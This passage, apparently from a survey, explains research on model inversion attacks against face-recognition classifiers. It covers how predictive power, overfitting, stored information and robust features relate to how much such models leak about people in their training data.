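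A convincing test would therefore tune the attack's loss, step size and starting points together for each model, including the undefended one. It would report the highest attack accuracy, since the owner needs to know the worst case. A real attacker couldn't measure which setting worked best, but could run all of them and keep every face. The test should also compare models with similar test accuracy, as in Ho and colleagues' experiment with saved models, so that a defence doesn't appear to work just because it made the classifier worse. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on what the model leaks, and a better search could raise it.

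## What successful inversion says about the target model

A model's owner can't try every possible attack, so it would help to know what makes a model easy to invert. Researchers have blamed its accuracy, its overfitting, the information it stores about the training photographs, and its reliance on features that people can see. These explanations sometimes conflict, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a leak.

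### Predictive power

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that links accuracy to inversion. They divide a photograph into a sensitive part $x_s$, such as the face, and a non-sensitive part $x_{ns}$, such as the background. The predictive power of the sensitive part for person $y$ is

$$U_f(x_{ns}, y) = \mathbb{E}_{X_s \sim p(X_s \mid y, x_{ns})}\left[\log p_f(y \mid X_s, x_{ns}) - \log p_f(y \mid x_{ns})\right].$$

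The first term is the log of the probability that model $f$ assigns to the right person given the whole photograph. The second is the log of that probability given only the background. The average is over real photographs of that person, so $U_f$ is large when including her face greatly raises the probability.

The attacker wants the true distribution of her faces, $p(X_s \mid y, x_{ns})$. The attacker has only the model and some general knowledge of faces, $p(X_s \mid x_{ns})$, which a generator can supply. Bayes' rule combines the two into the best available estimate:

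$$p_f(X_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \propto p_f(y \mid X_s, x_{ns})\, p(X_s \mid x_{ns}).$$

The theorem compares two models. If $U_{f_1} \geq U_{f_2}$ for every person, then the estimate from $f_1$ is at least as close to the truth as the estimate from $f_2$, as measured by the KL divergence. This follows almost directly from Bayes' rule, because substituting the estimate into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(X_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p_f(X_s \mid y, x_{ns})\bigr) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(X_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p(X_s \mid x_{ns})\bigr) - U_f(x_{ns}, y).$$

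The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so any gain in predictive power brings the attacker's estimate closer to the truth by the same amount.

For example, suppose half of all people wear glasses, but employee 412 wears them in 80% of her photographs. Model A gives her a probability of 0.08 when a face has glasses and 0.02 when it doesn't. The attacker can use Bayes' rule to correctly infer that she wears glasses in 80% of her photographs. Model B gives her 0.05 either way, so the attacker's estimate stays at 50%. The predictive power is 0.19 for model A and zero for model B.

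An overconfident model C might give her 0.0999 with glasses and 0.0001 without, so the attacker would conclude that she wears them 99.9% of the time. Under the theorem, model C is the hardest of the three to invert, with a predictive power of −0.69, because this estimate is the furthest from the truth. But an attacker who wants one picture of her would draw her with glasses using either model A or model C. Real attacks likewise produce a few high-scoring faces rather than the whole distributions that the theorem ranks.

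It also assumes an attacker who has good general knowledge of faces and can compute the whole estimate. Real searches can get stuck, as they did on many of the defended models that adapted attacks later inverted.

To test how predictive power affects inversion, Zhang and colleagues measured it as the test accuracy a model loses when given only the non-sensitive parts of its input. They varied predictive power by changing the number of training photographs per person, using dropout (switching off random units during training) and using batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network). Across architectures, models with more predictive power were generally easier to invert.

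Accuracy doesn't fully explain how easily a model can be inverted. Ho and colleagues' ResNet-18 models were about equally accurate, yet some were far easier to invert than others.

### Overfitting

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They found that overfitting, where a model does much worse on new data than on its training data, increases the privacy risk to people in the training set.

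The link between overfitting and privacy leakage is most direct for membership inference. Suppose an attacker guesses that a photograph was in the training set whenever the model names the person correctly. If the model is right about every training photograph and 80% of new ones, the attacker flags all of the training photographs and 80% of the others. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 20 percentage points. For this attack, the advantage always equals the gap between training and test accuracy.

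They define the advantage of an inversion attack in a similar way, as

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{training record}] - \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{record from the population}].$$

They then analysed the warfarin attack, which two of them, Fredrikson and Jha, had helped to design. In the simplest case, the gene has two equally common variants, and switching from one to the other changes the predicted dose by $\tau$. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of $\sigma_S$ for training patients and $\sigma_D$ for everyone else. The advantage is then

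$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The first term is how often the attacker is right about training patients, and the second is the same for other patients. The table shows three cases with $\sigma_S = 1$ and $\sigma_D = 2$.

| Effect of the gene on the dose ($\tau$) | Correct for training patients | Correct for other patients | Advantage |
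|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 points |

In the last row, the attacker can infer nearly every patient's gene from the dose, yet the advantage is almost zero. Yeom and colleagues intended this. If the formula works equally well for people outside the training set, they attribute the attacker's success to a pattern in the population, not to the model. They also considered comparing the attacker with a guesser who has no access to the model, as earlier work had done. They decided against it because a more accurate model would then appear to leak more, even if it behaved the same on training patients as on everyone else.

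Zhang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Yeom and colleagues' because, at a fixed training accuracy, more overfitting means lower test accuracy and so less predictive power. Zhang and colleagues explain that Yeom and colleagues' attacker already knows the full distribution of features and labels, while their own attacker is trying to learn it. For a face recogniser, Yeom and colleagues' attacker would know what employee 412 looks like before seeing the model. Their analysis therefore leaves out what the model reveals about a class, which Zhang and colleagues' theorem measures. Overfitting matters for what a model reveals about particular records, and predictive power matters for what it reveals about a class.

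A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its training data private. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that adds extra examples computed from the real ones with a secret key. The resulting networks still generalised well, but anyone with the key could query them to find out which photographs were in the training set. An owner who relies on someone else's training software could therefore release such a model without noticing.

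### Stored information about the photographs

Defences such as MID and BiDO are based on the idea that a model leaks because it stores too much information about its inputs. Rasmus Torp, Shailen Smith and Adam Breuer tested this idea in three ways in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026).

First, they measured HSIC, the dependence measure that BiDO penalises, after each of the four main blocks of several ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. If the idea were right, models that resist inversion should have low HSIC values.

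| Model | Plug & Play attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| TL-DMI | 19% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16% | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| RoLSS | 47% | 72.1 | 72.3 | 29.7 | 61.9 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, retuned to lower HSIC | 82% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

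The two models that resisted best had almost the same HSIC as the undefended one, while the model with the lowest HSIC in the first three blocks was among the easiest to invert. The result was similar for a smaller network, ResNet-18, where retuning BiDO cut HSIC in the first block from 73.8 to 4.4 but attack accuracy rose from 53% to 82%.

This is good evidence that HSIC doesn't predict leakage, but weaker evidence about how much information a layer contains. Each block computes its output only from the previous block's output, so block 4 can't contain more information about the photograph than block 2 does. In the retuned model, however, HSIC rises from 1.3 at block 2 to 71.8 at block 4. HSIC must therefore depend heavily on how a layer arranges its information, so a low value doesn't show that the information is gone.

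Second, they shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each "person" became a random mix of different people. The network could then learn the labels only by memorising the photographs one by one. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training photographs and 0.1% on new ones. Plug & Play failed against it. The distance from its reconstructions to the nearest private photograph in the attacked class was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a network trained on the correct labels. (Attack accuracy means nothing here, because no class corresponds to a person.)

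So a network can memorise its whole training set and Plug & Play can still fail against it. That makes sense if the attack recovers what the photographs in a class have in common, since shuffling the labels leaves them with almost nothing in common. The network still isn't private. By Yeom and colleagues' measure, the gap between its training and test accuracy gives an attacker who has a photograph and its shuffled label a membership inference advantage of about 99.5 points out of a possible 100. An attack designed to find individual photographs might also succeed where Plug & Play failed.

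Third, Torp and colleagues deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every photograph before training. To choose which to keep, they put a layer with one weight per pixel position in front of the network, and penalised the weights so that most fell to zero. They then trained a new network with the same positions blanked out in every photograph. The table compares this network with others of similar test accuracy.

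| ResNet-152 model | Test accuracy | Plug & Play | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 95.8% | 88% | 99% |
| Whole photographs, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63% | 89% |
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59% | 86% |
| TL-DMI, whole photographs | 91.1% | 16% | 42% |

Deleting nearly all the pixels protected the model hardly better than stopping its training early. The result also undermines a type of mathematical guarantee that limits how precisely an attacker can estimate each training pixel. The guarantee is perfect for a pixel that the network never saw, but it covers only unbiased estimates, which use no outside knowledge. It therefore doesn't apply to an attacker whose generator supplies outside knowledge about faces.

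The network may still have learned a lot about each person's face. The 2.2% of each photograph's 50,176 pixels that remained are about as many as in a 33-by-33-pixel thumbnail, which is often enough to recognise someone. They were also the pixels most useful for telling people apart, and the generator filled in the rest with a plausible face. The experiment therefore shows that an attack doesn't need the model to have stored the photographs, but it doesn't show that the amount the model learned about a person's appearance is irrelevant.

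### Visible features

Torp and colleagues attribute differences in leakage to the kind of features a model uses. If a model recognises employee 412 by the shape of her jaw, the search can use that feature because a generator can draw it. A model that relies on a faint pattern across many pixels may be just as accurate, but following its gradient doesn't lead to her face.

They measured reliance on such patterns by robust accuracy, the share of photographs a model still identifies after an attacker has changed every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ in the most damaging way. All the models scored zero at the usual limit, 3.1% of the pixel range, so they used much smaller ones and fitted

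$$\text{leakage} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}.$$

Here leakage is attack accuracy, $A$ is ordinary test accuracy, and $A_\varepsilon$ is robust accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$. Fitted to 18 models, either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, the formula explained about 95% of the variance in leakage ($R^2 \approx 0.95$) and was off by four or five percentage points on average. The undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub correctly identified 90% of photographs at a limit of 0.0005, and the attack on it was 88% accurate. The model trained with TL-DMI identified none at that limit, and the attack on it was 19% accurate.

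They report that test accuracy adds little once robust accuracy is in the formula, but the data are not enough to establish this. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is −0.01, with a margin of error of 1.03 either way, so one more point of test accuracy could go with anything from about a point less leakage to about a point more. For most of the models, robust accuracy at the smallest limit is also nearly the same as test accuracy, so including it in the formula already partly accounts for test accuracy. With 18 models and five fitted numbers, a close fit is not very surprising.

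Their second experiment is stronger because it changes the features directly. In each step of AT-AT, the trainer takes a photograph of employee 87, finds a tiny change that makes the current network answer "employee 412", and then trains the network to give that answer. To a person, the photograph still shows employee 87, so the network can learn the answer only from the invisible change. Ordinary training on unaltered photographs continues alongside and keeps the model accurate. (This is the reverse of adversarial training.)

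Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to get the extra term. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. The weight of the term mattered little. At a quarter of the usual weight, attack accuracy was 10% and test accuracy was 94%. At nearly four times the usual weight, attack accuracy was 7% and test accuracy was 90%.

The AT-AT models predict well and resist inversion, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem because the theorem covers every pattern that helps the model, including those that people can't see. An ideal attacker could recover these invisible patterns from an AT-AT model and score well under the theorem without learning what employee 412 looks like. A model's predictive power therefore determines how much an ideal attacker can learn about a class, but how much of that a face generator can show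 depends on the type of features the model uses.

The low attack accuracy also doesn't prove that an AT-AT model protects her face against every attack. Torp and colleagues tested only white-box searches, which follow the model's gradient. An attacker could instead train an ordinary surrogate on the AT-AT model's outputs for public photographs, then invert the surrogate. The surrogate might learn visible features that correlate with those outputs, although an AT-AT model may give less useful outputs for strangers' faces.

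### Extending the test to other kinds of training

Torp and colleagues had expected their formula to fail for defences that disrupt the attacker's search. The same three researchers returned to the formula three months later, in the work on adapted attacks. Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to a wider set of models, including some with such defences, some adversarially trained at two strengths, and some trained with MixUp, which uses blends of two photographs. With standard attacks and the usual evaluator, the fit dropped from 0.95 to 0.317. Adversarially trained models leaked far less than their robustness predicted.

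They then refitted the formula on the same four kinds of model as before (undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI) and tested its predictions on eight others. Of the study's 13 kinds of training, they left out only AT-AT, because it deliberately lowers robustness. The table shows how the fit changed with the attack and the evaluator. The error is the root mean square, which gives large misses more weight.

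| Attack | Evaluator | Fit on models not used for fitting ($R^2$) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Adapted | Usual | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Adapted | Robust | 0.740 | 16 points |

Refitting the formula alone raised the value from 0.317 to 0.598, which is much of the improvement to 0.740. The rest comes from better attacks and a different evaluator.

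Part of the gain from the robust evaluator may also be circular. If it favours adversarially trained models simply because they learned the same way, it would strengthen the measured link between robustness and leakage even if their reconstructions looked no more like the person. The adapted attack also strengthens the link, and its gain doesn't have this problem. It suggests that some defended models seemed to be exceptions only because the standard search had failed on them.

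An error of 16 points is still too large for an owner to rely on robust accuracy instead of running an attack, but robust accuracy could help flag suspicious results. If a defended model is about as robust as an undefended one but seems to leak far less, the attack may have been badly tuned.

### Training for aligned gradients

Peng and colleagues approached the same question through the gradient. They suspected that a model leaks more when its gradients lie closer to the surface of images that a generator can produce. To test this, they took a trained FaceNet face recogniser and continued training it with an extra term:

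$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \beta\, \frac{\bigl\|P_x \sum_i \nabla_x f_i(x)\bigr\|}{\bigl\|\sum_i \nabla_x f_i(x)\bigr\|}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f_i$ is the logit for person $i$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the extra term. $P_x$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of realistic images. The trainer doesn't know which generator an attacker will use, so Peng and colleagues estimated this surface from the decoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE. The fraction is the alignment score during training.

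They saved three versions as training went on and ran an updated form of Zhang and colleagues' attack on each.

| Version | Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Versions A and B leaked slightly more than the original even though they were less accurate, which predictive power alone wouldn't explain. Version C had the best-aligned gradients but leaked the least. Peng and colleagues think this is because it had lost too much accuracy. If so, an attack needs both a model that has learned the person's features and gradients that can guide a generator.

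The increase is only three points, and it could partly come from the evaluator, which had no adversarial training. The experiment also changes alignment and accuracy together, so it can't separate their effects. The ranking of ordinary models supports the hypothesis even less. Smith and colleagues found that the alignment score explained 24% of the differences in leakage among the models used for fitting and only 9% among the other models, much less than robust accuracy did.

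The link may still be real, because robust models tend to have gradients that trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and a face generator can change its images in those directions. Robustness may predict leakage better because it is a property of the model, while the alignment score also depends on the generator, the loss and the point the search has reached.

Nearly all the evidence on visible features comes from white-box attacks on networks that recognise celebrities' faces, though Torp and colleagues also tested AT-AT on dog breeds. Most of this evidence is correlational, and the randomised comparison of ten AT-AT models used one architecture and one dataset. The pattern may not hold for a model trained on medical records, where people can read every input and the distinction between visible and invisible features makes less sense.

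### When learning about a class is a leak

Even a perfect reconstruction of a class may not breach anyone's privacy. In lecture slides from 2017, Vitaly Shmatikov, one of Shokri's co-authors on membership inference, discussed images that Hitaj and colleagues' GAN had recovered from a jointly trained model. The images look very similar to the training data, and he asked whether that means privacy is broken. He recommended *Statistical inference considered harmful*, a 2016 post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. The objection is that an attacker who learns what a class looks like has inferred something about the world, and no one's record has leaked.

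The objection is strongest when the attacker would learn the same thing from a model trained without a given person's data. This is true of a classifier of handwritten digits. It is also true of the warfarin formula, as Shokri and colleagues argued, so a patient can't prevent the inference by withholding her record.

When each class in a face recogniser is one person, what an attacker learns about someone depends on her data, even if it doesn't depend on any one photograph. If the company removed all photographs of employee 412 and trained again, the new model would have no class for her, and an attacker could learn nothing about her face from it. Torp and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, because the attack recovers a person's appearance without needing the model to memorise her photographs.

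Yeom and colleagues' measure would not detect this leak, because it compares training photographs of employee 412 with other photographs of her, and a good reconstruction of her face resembles both equally. A comparison with an attacker who doesn't have the model would detect it. *A Methodology for Modeling Model Inversion Attacks* (2016) raised the question of how to quantify the additional leakage from access to the model. Zhang and colleagues' control, which used the generator without the target, is one practical way to do this for faces.

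Comparing an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't works for faces, because without the model the attacker knows nothing about employee 412. For the warfarin formula, the same comparison would count a medical fact as a leak, which Yeom and colleagues wanted to avoid. The right comparison therefore depends on whether the class describes a person or a population.

How much inversion reveals about individuals depends more on the number of people in a class than on whether the attack recovers a class or a single example. If a hospital's model has a class for a rare disease and only three of its patients had it, a typical X-ray from that class might closely resemble one of theirs. With 3,000 patients, it would mostly show the disease.

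The harm also depends on what the attacker already knows. The experiments use celebrities, whose faces anyone can look up, so their attack accuracies measure how well the attacks work, not how much harm they do. If the attacker knows employee 412's name and she has a public profile with a photograph, the reconstruction adds little. If the model recognises people on a confidential list, such as a clinic's patients, the attacker may know only that class 412 exists. A recognisable reconstruction could then let the attacker identify that person by searching for a matching face online.
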